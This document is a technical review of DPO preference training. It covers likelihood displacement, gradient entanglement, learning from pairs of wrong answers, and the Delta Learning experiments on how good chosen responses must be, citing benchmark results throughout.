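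The difference between the two output vectors also determines which tokens gain. The log-probability of any other token changes at a rate given by the inner product of its output vector with that difference, plus an amount that is the same for all of them. Output vectors often encode meaning, so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the one for "No" may remove much of the negation that the words share. In Gemma-2B, the difference had a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it. Training this model to prefer "No" to "Never" thus moves the hidden state mostly in directions unrelated to "No", and those directions may favour "Yes". The perpendicular component was larger for all six combinations of model and word pair measured, though only slightly for "Sure" and "Yes" in Llama-3-8B (0.71 against 0.67).

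Longer responses have a hidden state at every token position. The theorem for this case adds up the inner products between the hidden states of the chosen response and those of the rejected one, and subtracts the inner products among the chosen response's own. Each has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Because more than 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, Razin and colleagues set them all to one. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

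$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected responses. For example, if H_w is (3, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3 when H_l is (4, 1) and 6 − 10 = −4 when H_l is (1, 3). A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

To test this prediction, they scored pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained each model separately on five subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the score ranking. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always produced a larger drop in chosen log-probability, and the lowest-scoring subsets produced an increase. Edit distance, a measure of how much two texts differ token by token, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it would.

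The score depends partly on length because hidden states in current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another. It therefore tends to rise with the length of the rejected response and fall with the length of the chosen one. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B, the chosen response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and the rejected one is a 16-token fragment with no instructions.

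CHES does not measure quality. If two bad responses differ enough in the model's hidden states, the theory predicts that training will make the chosen one more likely. If they are similar, the chosen one will probably become less likely, but CHES can't be used to predict which responses will become more likely. Razin and colleagues also derive a formula for that, but they found it hard to characterize the long responses that become more likely.

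Razin and colleagues prove, again for one-token responses, that training on a pair for one prompt can lower the probability of the chosen token for another prompt, even if the two pairs share no tokens. Training on the first pair also tends to shift probability on the second prompt towards the first pair's chosen token. If that token is a poor answer, training can therefore make it more likely on other prompts too.

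### Entangled gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the same interaction in terms of gradients, without assuming anything about how the model is built. Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g_l that of the rejected response's. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

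$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big),$$

where C is positive. Because each change depends on the other response's gradient, they call the effect gradient entanglement. There are three possible outcomes:

| Inner product of the two gradients | Chosen response | Rejected response |
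|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Between the two, with the chosen gradient shorter | Falls | Falls faster |
| Between the two, with the rejected gradient shorter | Rises faster | Rises |

The example with Z moves from the top row of this table to the middle one. At the start, the inner product of the gradients with respect to h is −0.13, below both squared lengths, so B becomes more likely and W less likely. After one unit of movement, the inner product is 0.57, between the squared lengths of B's gradient (0.23) and W's (1.91), so both responses lose probability. The sensitivity analysis of Morimura and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

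Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, which tends to lower the log-probabilities of both responses. But the direction also depends on the model. When they trained two models on the same dataset of Reddit summaries, both log-probabilities tended to rise in Mistral 7B and fall in Llama-3 8B. A poor chosen response could therefore become more likely in one model and less likely in another.

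The effect on the chosen response can also change during a run. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) derives conditions under which the rejected response becomes less likely while the chosen one does not. These conditions apply at each point in training, so a run may not meet them at first but meet them later.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews two other explanations. According to one, DPO must lower the probability of the chosen responses. The average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over responses sampled from the reference model is minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. If the chosen responses are typical of what the reference model writes, their average log-ratio should also be negative. But the chosen responses are a selected part of what the reference model writes, and the KL result applies only to the average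 over everything it writes. In the example with G, B and W, that average was negative, but B's probability still rose. Chosen responses also gained probability in the low-CHES subsets, so a fall is not inevitable.

The other explanation is the squeezing effect. Lowering one token's log-probability by gradient descent raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the most probable tokens gain the most. But in DPO with a fixed hidden state, raising the chosen token's log-probability contributes the same terms with opposite signs, and they cancel. Razin and colleagues conclude that squeezing cannot fully explain displacement and that changes in the hidden state must also contribute.

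### Training on a single pair of words

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement occurs without long responses or large datasets. They used prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model would say it. They first gave each model a short round of SFT on one-word answers, then trained it with DPO for 100 steps on one randomly chosen prompt, with one preferred and one rejected token. They ran the DPO training ten times for each pair of words and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step, so that unstable training could not explain the results.

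The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Drop in the chosen token | Some tokens with opposite or different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
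| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two words in a pair had opposite meanings, the words that gained notable probability were variants of the chosen word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a leading space. Razin and colleagues call this shift benign. When the two words had similar meanings, some of the probability went to answers with a different or even opposite meaning, a shift they call catastrophic.

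These drops are measured between two points during training, so the chosen token's probability did not always end lower than it began. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.87 by step 5. It then fell, as in the example with Z, but at step 100 it was still 0.18 above its starting value.

The harmful shift can also be temporary, so the result depends on when training stops. When the same model was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 by step 5. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space, which is a good substitute for the chosen answer.

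When Razin and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, chosen tokens still lost probability in every model, but only Gemma-2B showed notable gains for words that did not match the chosen one. The experiment shows that displacement can happen with a single pair and that the probability can go to an opposite answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, where responses are much longer.

### When refusal training reduces refusals

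For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and used 85% of them for training. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better of the two.

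Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. In the chosen response it declined to write an email encouraging women to join, and in the rejected one it declined to help with a pyramid scheme. Both ended with the same offer of other help. A pair like this contains almost no information about whether to refuse.

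After one epoch of DPO, the average log-probability of the chosen responses had fallen by 48.1 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 59.2 in Gemma-2B-IT. Both models also refused less often. Llama-3-8B-Instruct now wrote the email for the pyramid scheme, and its refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate had dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts.

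The training settings may partly explain the size of these drops. For each model, Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and used the largest that kept training stable. They also trained only on unsafe prompts, whereas developers usually mix many kinds of data. But the training had no competing goal, such as making the models more helpful, that could explain the drops.

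In most of these pairs, the chosen response was a refusal, which is a good response. It was poor when neither response was a refusal, because the chosen one then answered a request that the model should have refused. Razin and colleagues also trained both models on only these non-refusal pairs, and the refusal rates dropped as they had with the full dataset. The chosen non-refusals became less likely too. Since refusals became rarer overall, the lost probability can't have gone to them, so the models must have written other non-refusals more often.

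This is direct evidence that a bad chosen response can become less likely while the model's behaviour gets worse. A single text can lose probability while other answers of the same kind gain it. The evidence is limited because Razin and colleagues give no separate refusal rates for this run and the dataset was small. At most about 110 of the roughly 370 training prompts could have produced two non-refusals.

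### Filtering similar pairs or imitating the chosen response

Razin and colleagues compared several ways to prevent the drop in refusals. They tried adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly increases the probability of the chosen response. They also tried training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 pairs. Another method used a separate "gold" dataset, in which human annotators had labelled a refusal and a non-refusal for every prompt.

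| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering increased refusals more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen responses became less likely with filtering and more likely with the SFT term. Razin and colleagues had tried three strengths for the SFT term and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, so the comparison was fair to it. The log-probability of the chosen responses was therefore a poor guide to the refusal rate, which was the result that mattered.

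Filtering probably worked because it kept mostly pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high CHES scores and were removed. In the mixed pairs, the refusal was always the chosen response, which was the contrast the developers wanted to teach. Filtering therefore removed many poor chosen responses along with many pairs of similar responses, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Keeping up to 15% of the data gave similar results, but keeping more caused refusals to drop again.

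An SFT term trains the model to imitate the chosen response, whether it is good or bad. This helps when both responses in a pair are refusals, but when neither is, the model learns to answer an unsafe request. Most of the chosen responses in this dataset were refusals, so the term did more good than it would in a dataset where most were unsafe.

Filtering may also discard useful data in other settings. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against removing pairs that are difficult or cause displacement, and proposes keeping them and training in a planned order, called a curriculum. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, its method did better than both DPO with an SFT term and DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalizes falls in the chosen response's probability. This does not contradict the results of Razin and colleagues, who had not tested whether CHES filtering helps with general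 instruction-following.

### Where the probability went in later experiments

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network on four prompts with ten possible responses, few enough to track the probability of each one. Four responses served as chosen, four served as rejected, and two never appeared in the pairs. The chosen responses gained probability early in training and lost it later, when the rejected ones had become very unlikely. The probability then moved to the two unseen responses.

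Yan and colleagues also varied how likely the responses in the same toy model were before training. A starting probability of 0.12 represented on-policy responses and 0.02 represented off-policy ones. When both the chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12, the best response peaked at about 0.6 and little probability went to unseen responses. Yan and colleagues think on-policy data helps because the rejected responses start out more likely and take longer to reach very low probabilities. In their toy model, however, the chosen response was always the best answer available, so moving probability away from it could only do harm.

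Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the movement in a real but small language model, Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. With ordinary DPO, the average changes in log-probability were as follows:

| Response | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Chosen | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
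| Unrelated | −27.55 |
| The model's most likely output | +5.85 |

Unrelated responses fell in likelihood even more than the rejected ones, and the model concentrated its probability on the outputs that were already most likely. The margin between chosen and rejected responses still grew by 14.45, so someone looking only at the margin would have judged the run a success.

Mouiche and Bahi propose a loss that pushes a rejected response down less strongly once it has become very unlikely. With one version, the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by only 8.48, but the chosen responses gained 1.17 and unrelated ones lost just 1.42. Judges preferred the responses of models trained this way in pairwise comparisons, so the smaller gap accompanied better answers, at least on these datasets and with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

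When the chosen response is poor, concentrating probability on the model's most likely output could help or hurt. If the chosen response is worse than what the model usually writes, the extra probability may go back to the model's better answers. But if the model's most likely output is wrong or unsafe, training makes that output even more likely. Log-probabilities alone can't show which happened, because they don't measure the quality of the output that became more likely.

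### When is a fall welcome?

In the example with G, B and W, the ideal policy lowered the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.07 and shifted that probability to G. Training should therefore sometimes make a poor chosen response less likely, and some losses are designed to do this when the model already writes better responses. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the quality of the responses that gain probability.

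The example with Z shows how much depends on this. Give B a reward of 0 and W a reward of −2, and compare the model before training with the model after one unit of movement along B − W:

| Reward of Z | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.40 | 0.48 |
| −4 | −1.00 | −1.57 |

Both rows have the same policy probabilities, loss, margin and fall in B. Displacement makes the model better if Z is a good answer and worse if Z is poorer than both responses in the pair.

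In mathematics and other tasks where few answers are correct, most alternatives to the chosen answer are bad. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO reduced performance on maths and reasoning, and notes that displacement can be especially harmful there. Nearly any shift of probability away from a correct chosen answer is a loss. Lowering the probability of a wrong one is not enough, because the probability may go to another wrong answer.

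A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is a more useful warning sign when developers know that those responses are good. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) trained agents for customer-service tasks and used the benchmark's annotations to remove pairs whose chosen sequence of actions already contained an error. Across 16 DPO configurations, selecting a version of the model by whether the chosen responses had become more probable than under the reference model worked better than selecting by the margin or the preference accuracy.

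That rule does not work for data with many poor chosen responses. A positive log-ratio would then mean the model has become more likely to write poor responses, and a negative one would not show what it writes instead. Developers can find out by sampling new responses from the trained model and judging them, as Razin and colleagues did when they measured refusal rates.

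## Can a model learn from two wrong answers?

Models have improved after DPO training on pairs of wrong answers in which one was less wrong. The gains were mostly small, and it is unclear how much came from the preference itself. Some models also improved when a wrong answer was marked as better than a right one.

### How to grade wrong answers

Suppose the shortest path between two points in a network has length 5. A model that gives a path of length 8 is wrong, but less wrong than one that gives a path of length 11. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, used this task and three others in which they could measure how close a wrong answer came to the right one. For a path of length w, they defined closeness as

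$$1 - \frac{|w - w_{\text{shortest}}|}{w_{\text{longest}} - w_{\text{shortest}}},$$

where the longest path is the longest one that visits no point twice. If that path has length 17, an answer of 8 scores 1 − 3/12 = 0.75 and an answer of 11 scores 0.5.

In the second task, Knowledge Crosswords, the model picks names for three blanks in a set of linked facts, and closeness is the share of blanks it fills correctly. In the third, it writes a biography, and closeness is the share of the biography's individual facts that Wikipedia supports. Yao and colleagues counted a biography as correct if this share was above 90%. The fourth task, COM², consists of multiple-choice questions about common sense. Closeness here is a plausibility score from another model, and that score can be wrong.

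The chosen answers in these pairs are all wrong, but they are not always worse than what the model usually writes. Before training, Llama3-8B, the model in these experiments, found the shortest path only 14.2% of the time, so the better of two wrong paths could easily be better than its average answer. It solved 55.5% of the crosswords, so a wrong crossword was worse than its usual answer.

### Can a judge tell which wrong answer is better?

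The closeness measures require the right answer, which nobody has for the problems where this kind of training would be most useful. Yao and colleagues therefore tested whether language models could rank wrong answers without being given the right one. They sampled ten answers per question from each of three models (Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o), discarded the correct ones and compared several ways of ranking the rest.

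Preferring the longer answer did slightly worse than chance. When GPT-4o compared two answers, its verdict agreed with the closeness measure in 56.2% of pairs. Agreement rose to 62.4% when the researchers dropped pairs for which the verdict changed when the answers were swapped. GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders only 59.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 only 12.8%.

In the best method, GPT-4o scored five answers at a time from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest score differences. GPT-4o ranked 70.9% of those pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to 64.1% when they kept half the pairs. With no filter it was 39.3%, below chance, because GPT-4o often gave both answers the same score and each tie counted as an error.

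Even the best method was unreliable when both answers were very bad. On the crosswords, it ranked two correct blanks above one 86.7% of the time, but one above none only 52.9% of the time. On a set of harder network problems and chess puzzles, its overall accuracy was 54.1%. GPT-4o was also much less accurate on its own wrong answers than on those of the two weaker models.

Studies of newer judges have found related weaknesses. According to *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), judges are worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones when few of the candidates are correct, because plausible wrong explanations can dominate the comparison. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that scoring answers one at a time produced ties in 67% of comparisons. When the task was to pick the better of two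 answers, direct comparison achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement over a random pick, against 21.1% for separate scores. Yao and colleagues had found scores more accurate than direct comparison, but their judge saw five answers together, and they discarded the pairs with small differences.

In mathematics, judges tend to be too generous to weak work. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that, without reference material, overscored proofs worth 0 to 2 points out of 7 by an average of 1.7 points. *RefGrader* (2025) reports a similar bias towards crediting incomplete outlines. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), judges often described serious flaws in a proof and still gave it a passing or overly generous score. Graders can also be too harsh. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) tested six configurations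 of recent models, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that models given the standard prompt sometimes failed to credit valid partial reasoning.

A judge that overrates every weak answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so overrating is harmful only when it is uneven. None of these later results measures how well a judge ranks two wrong answers, so the 70.9% from 2024 is the most direct figure, although it comes from a judge that is now old.

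### What happened after training

Yao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with DPO on 4,000 wrong-over-wrong pairs per run. They did eight runs for each task, one for each combination of four ways of ordering the answers and two sources of answers (Llama3-8B alone, or all three models). Three of the orderings came from GPT-4o, and the fourth, called the oracle, came from the closeness measure.

Averaged over all tasks and runs, accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points. The answers that were still wrong were 0.074 closer to correct on the scale from 0 to 1. Calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell by 0.044. The table gives the average of the eight runs for each task.

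| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Closeness of wrong answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 22.5% | 0.750 to 0.829 | 0.649 to 0.542 |
| Biographies | 2.7% | 8.0% | 0.532 to 0.667 | 0.576 to 0.521 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.5% | 58.7% | 0.466 to 0.523 | 0.235 to 0.222 |
| COM² | 66.9% | 68.3% | 0.312 to 0.337 | 0.053 to 0.052 |

Accuracy rose most on the two tasks where the model had usually been wrong. This fits the theory that raising the probability of a bad answer helps only if that answer is better than the model's usual output. Yao and colleagues suggest another reason: these two tasks are open-ended and leave more room for improvement than multiple-choice questions. Both explanations fit the same two tasks, so the results can't separate them.

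The test sets were small, with 38 questions for the shortest-path task and about 62 for each of the others. Each shortest-path question counts for 2.6 percentage points, so the gain of 8.3 points is about three questions. The gain on COM² is less than one question. The researchers also used a single random seed and chose each run's training settings from 81 combinations, using validation sets as small as the test sets.

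The benefits did not extend to every task. On two related tasks left out of training, wrong answers came closer to correct by 0.118 on average, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Yao and colleagues also trained on medical exam questions and college-level science problems, for which they had no measure of closeness. Accuracy on the medical questions was 56.6% before training and between 54.8% and 56.5% after. On the science problems, it was 10.5% before training and between 6.8% and 10.8% after.

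### How much would a right answer add?

Yao and colleagues also trained the model on pairs with a right answer as the chosen response. The best such setup raised accuracy by 13.4 points on average, compared with 7.0 for the best wrong-over-wrong setup. However, the 7.0 average includes the biographies, which the 13.4 average leaves out. On the three tasks included in both averages, the best wrong-over-wrong setup gained 6.4 points.

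The next table compares training sets built from the answers of all three models. In the wrong-over-wrong pairs, both answers are wrong, and GPT-4o's scores determined which one was used as the chosen response. Only the pairs with the largest score differences were kept.

| Task | Before training | Two wrong answers | Half of each kind | Right over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.5% | 56.5% | 71.1% | 78.7% |
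| COM² | 66.9% | 67.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 30.3% | 30.8% | 26.8% |

Most of the advantage of including right answers came from the crosswords, where the model already solved more than half the problems. This corresponds to the case in the earlier example with G, B and W where the data lack a comparison with G, the good answer. On the shortest-path task, training on pairs of wrong answers did slightly better than training on pairs with a right one, but the difference was little more than one question.

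### Training on every combination of right and wrong

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later tested a stronger model, Nemotron-8B, which had already been trained for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers trained it on maths solutions written by the smaller Nemotron-4B, which was about equally good at maths (over seven benchmarks, the 8B model averaged 71.1% and the 4B model 70.5%). They built four training sets from the same 3,500 problems, covering every combination of correct and incorrect answers.

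All four sets raised the maths average, to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correct answers chosen over incorrect ones did best, and pairs of two incorrect answers did worst, at 0.8 points above the starting model. Incorrect answers chosen over correct ones also produced a gain. On science and other technical questions outside the training data, the scores were even closer together:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score on technical questions |
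|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, not from whether the final answer is right. Other experiments in the study also suggest that reasoning quality matters. In one, they paired solutions from two weaker models, s1-7B and s1-3B, and always chose the one from s1-7B without checking the answers. These models average about 51% and 35% on the same maths benchmarks. DPO on these pairs still improved Nemotron-8B about as much as DPO on verified pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. SFT on the s1-7B solutions alone made Nemotron-8B worse.

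They then replaced s1-7B with increasingly capable models, keeping s1-3B as the source of rejected solutions. Maths scores changed little, but scores on technical questions and coding rose. An AI judge rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the differences between chosen and rejected solutions widened on all five. The difference in step coherence (whether each step follows logically from the one before) grew from 0.96 to 2.08.

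Selecting pairs by these ratings also made training more efficient. With s1-32B as the source of chosen solutions, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in any one quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Step coherence was the most consistently useful quality to select on, but it was hard to distinguish from having a sensible overall plan because the top 1,000 pairs for the two qualities overlapped by 87.1%. Lee and colleagues report no comparison with a random subset of the same size, so some of the efficiency gain may be because 5,000 pairs were enough, however they were chosen.

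### Did the models learn from the order?

The ranking of the answers does not easily explain why training a model to prefer incorrect answers over correct ones improved it. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses exactly reverses the gradient. If a small step on pairs where the correct answer is chosen improves the model, the same step on the swapped pairs should make it worse by about as much. Lee and colleagues do not report whether the two sets of pairs contained the same solutions, but both came from the same model and the same problems.

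Reasoning quality does not easily explain the result either, because the incorrect solutions would have to be better reasoned, on average, than the correct ones they were paired with. Lee and colleagues report no quality ratings for these four training sets. They also do not report how they decided which of two incorrect solutions to mark as chosen, so the 0.8-point gain may not have come from preferring less-wrong answers.

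The way the researchers selected models may have raised the scores in all four runs. For each run, they chose the best-performing version of the model from before the loss converged. They do not say how they measured performance, but if they used the benchmarks themselves, the selection alone could lift each run above the starting model. The differences are also small enough for chance to matter. Two of the seven maths benchmarks are years of the AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. Solving one more of those problems every time would raise the overall average by almost half a point.

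Likelihood displacement is another possible cause. If training shifts probability towards answers the model already favours, and those answers are usually right, accuracy could rise whichever response is marked as chosen. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

A model can also learn from wrong solutions without comparing them. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, sampled 48,000 solutions to 3,000 maths problems from Qwen3-4B and trained other models with SFT on either the 22,222 correct ones or the 25,778 incorrect ones. Training on only incorrect solutions gave 94.7% of the gain from correct ones. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose by 21.5 points on the problems for which it had seen only wrong solutions, compared with 23.3 points after training on correct ones. Yu and colleagues think the models learned how to organize long reasoning, which a solution can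 show even if a mistake makes its final answer wrong.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly reports that SFT on a stronger model's wrong solutions sometimes helped more than SFT on correct solutions written by people. But this does not hold for every task. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning about reading-comprehension questions did worse with only incorrect examples than with correct or mixed ones. Imitation can't explain the s1-7B result of Lee and colleagues, because SFT on those solutions lowered scores while DPO raised them.

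*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews reinforcement learning experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correctness. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the Qwen gain to memorized benchmark problems and to the model getting used to the prompt format. Another explanation, from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), is that random updates sometimes reinforce a skill the model already has. DPO works differently, so its gains may have other causes, but a higher benchmark score does not prove that the training signal was informative.

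Neither Yao and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report a simple control for pairs of two wrong answers: training on the same pairs with the preferred answer chosen at random, and again with every preference reversed. If the model learns something from the less wrong answers, the original preferences should give the best results and the reversed ones the worst.

The closest substitute is Yao and colleagues' comparison of four orderings. The oracle was always right according to the closeness measure, yet it raised accuracy by only about 4 to 5 points on average. GPT-4o's scores were often wrong, but they raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points when the researchers kept only the pairs with the largest score differences. The researchers found no significant link between an ordering's accuracy and the size of the improvement, except on the biographies, where better orderings did help. The filtered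 pairs may also have had larger quality gaps, so the comparison doesn't show whether order matters little or whether large gaps make up for some wrong labels.

### Why unsafe answers may be different

On the shortest-path task, a model that learns to prefer a path of length 8 to one of length 11 may learn to look for shorter paths, which can lead it to the correct path of length 5. For many unsafe prompts, learning to prefer the less harmful of two unsafe answers does not lead to a good answer in this way. If two guides to reading a partner's private messages are both accurate, the vaguer one may do less harm, but a model that learns to write vaguer guides has not learned to refuse. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, models refused less often after training only on pairs of non-refusals.

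The same problem can arise with useless answers. If two replies ignore the question, the more polite one may be labeled as preferred, and training on that pair teaches the model to be polite without teaching it to answer.

Yao and colleagues limited their study to questions with indisputable answers and warn against ranking wrong answers on social topics. A judge might rate "people from certain neighbourhoods are more likely to commit crimes" as less wrong than "people from certain neighbourhoods are all criminals". DPO would then train the model to prefer the milder stereotype, although the developers want it to produce neither.

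## How good does the chosen response have to be?

Two studies from 2025 reach different conclusions about how good the chosen response has to be. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can improve from pairs in which both responses are weaker than its own, as long as one is better than the other. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters most and the gap in quality between the two responses matters much less. Both studies ran their main experiments on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT but not preference training. They agree more than their conclusions suggest, because both found that DPO could still help when the chosen responses were weak.

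### Preferring weak responses and imitating them

Geng and colleagues call the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses the "delta". They hypothesize that when the chosen responses are no better than what the model already writes, SFT on them should leave the model unchanged or make it worse, but DPO on the full pairs should train the model to write better responses than the chosen ones.

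They first tested this on UltraFeedback, after removing every response from a model with an Arena rating above 1100. The strongest remaining source was Vicuna-33B (1091). They then trained two newer, higher-rated models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (1103) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1176). The table shows averages over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After DPO on the pairs | After SFT on the chosen responses |
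|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 59.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 64.5 | 56.1 |

SFT hurt the larger model most on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with another model's, and on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions. SFT lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.9 to 8.9, while DPO raised it from 24.9 to 26.3. On IFEval, SFT lowered the score from 78.2 to 59.9, while DPO raised it to 81.1. SFT raises the probability of everything in a weak response, including its faults. DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected response, so the effects of faults that the chosen and rejected responses share can largely cancel.

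The gains from DPO were small, and a gain alone would not prove that the models learned from which response was preferred. Geng and colleagues therefore ran a control with the preferences reversed, which the experiments on two wrong answers lacked. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a smaller 3B model from the same family answered the same 50,000 prompts. The larger model then trained with its own answers as the chosen responses and the smaller model's as the rejected ones, so no chosen response could be better than what it already wrote. Its average across eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the preferences reversed instead lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The researchers chose the training settings using only GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so the other seven benchmarks did not affect that choice.

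### Three headings, two headings and eighty-one

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold headings in a response. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to include bold sections and built training sets of 16,384 examples from responses with known numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
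| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

The clearest evidence that a model can learn which way to change its output from two examples that both fall short of it comes from an experiment on headings. The model normally wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced that number, but training it to prefer three headings to two increased it. Reversing the preference pairs reduced it.

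It is also a clear case of overshoot. After training, the model put nearly every word in bold as a separate heading. One response went from five headings to 89 and became almost unreadable. Nobody who asks for bold sections wants such an answer, yet it was an enormous improvement by the experiment's definition of quality. The pairs gave evidence that three headings are better than two, but none about whether 81 are better than six. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it does not hold the number of headings at a sensible level. The researchers also chose the training settings on a validation set, and if they counted headings there too, that choice favoured the most extreme run. SFT on responses with nine headings also overshot, to 24.6, so the problem is not limited to DPO.

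Many features of ordinary preference data, such as length, detail and caution, help only in moderation. Geng and colleagues saw a mild example of this when they had GPT-4o relabel one of their datasets. The model trained on the new labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the model trained on the original labels did, and scored worse on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. The researchers suspect GPT-4o tends to prefer longer answers.

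### Replacing strong responses with weak ones

For a larger test, Geng and colleagues rebuilt the preference data of Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models. In the original recipe, strong models with up to 72 billion parameters respond to 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the responses, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but, without using a judge, took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from an even smaller model of the same family. When the model that wrote the chosen responses had 3 billion parameters, generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation.

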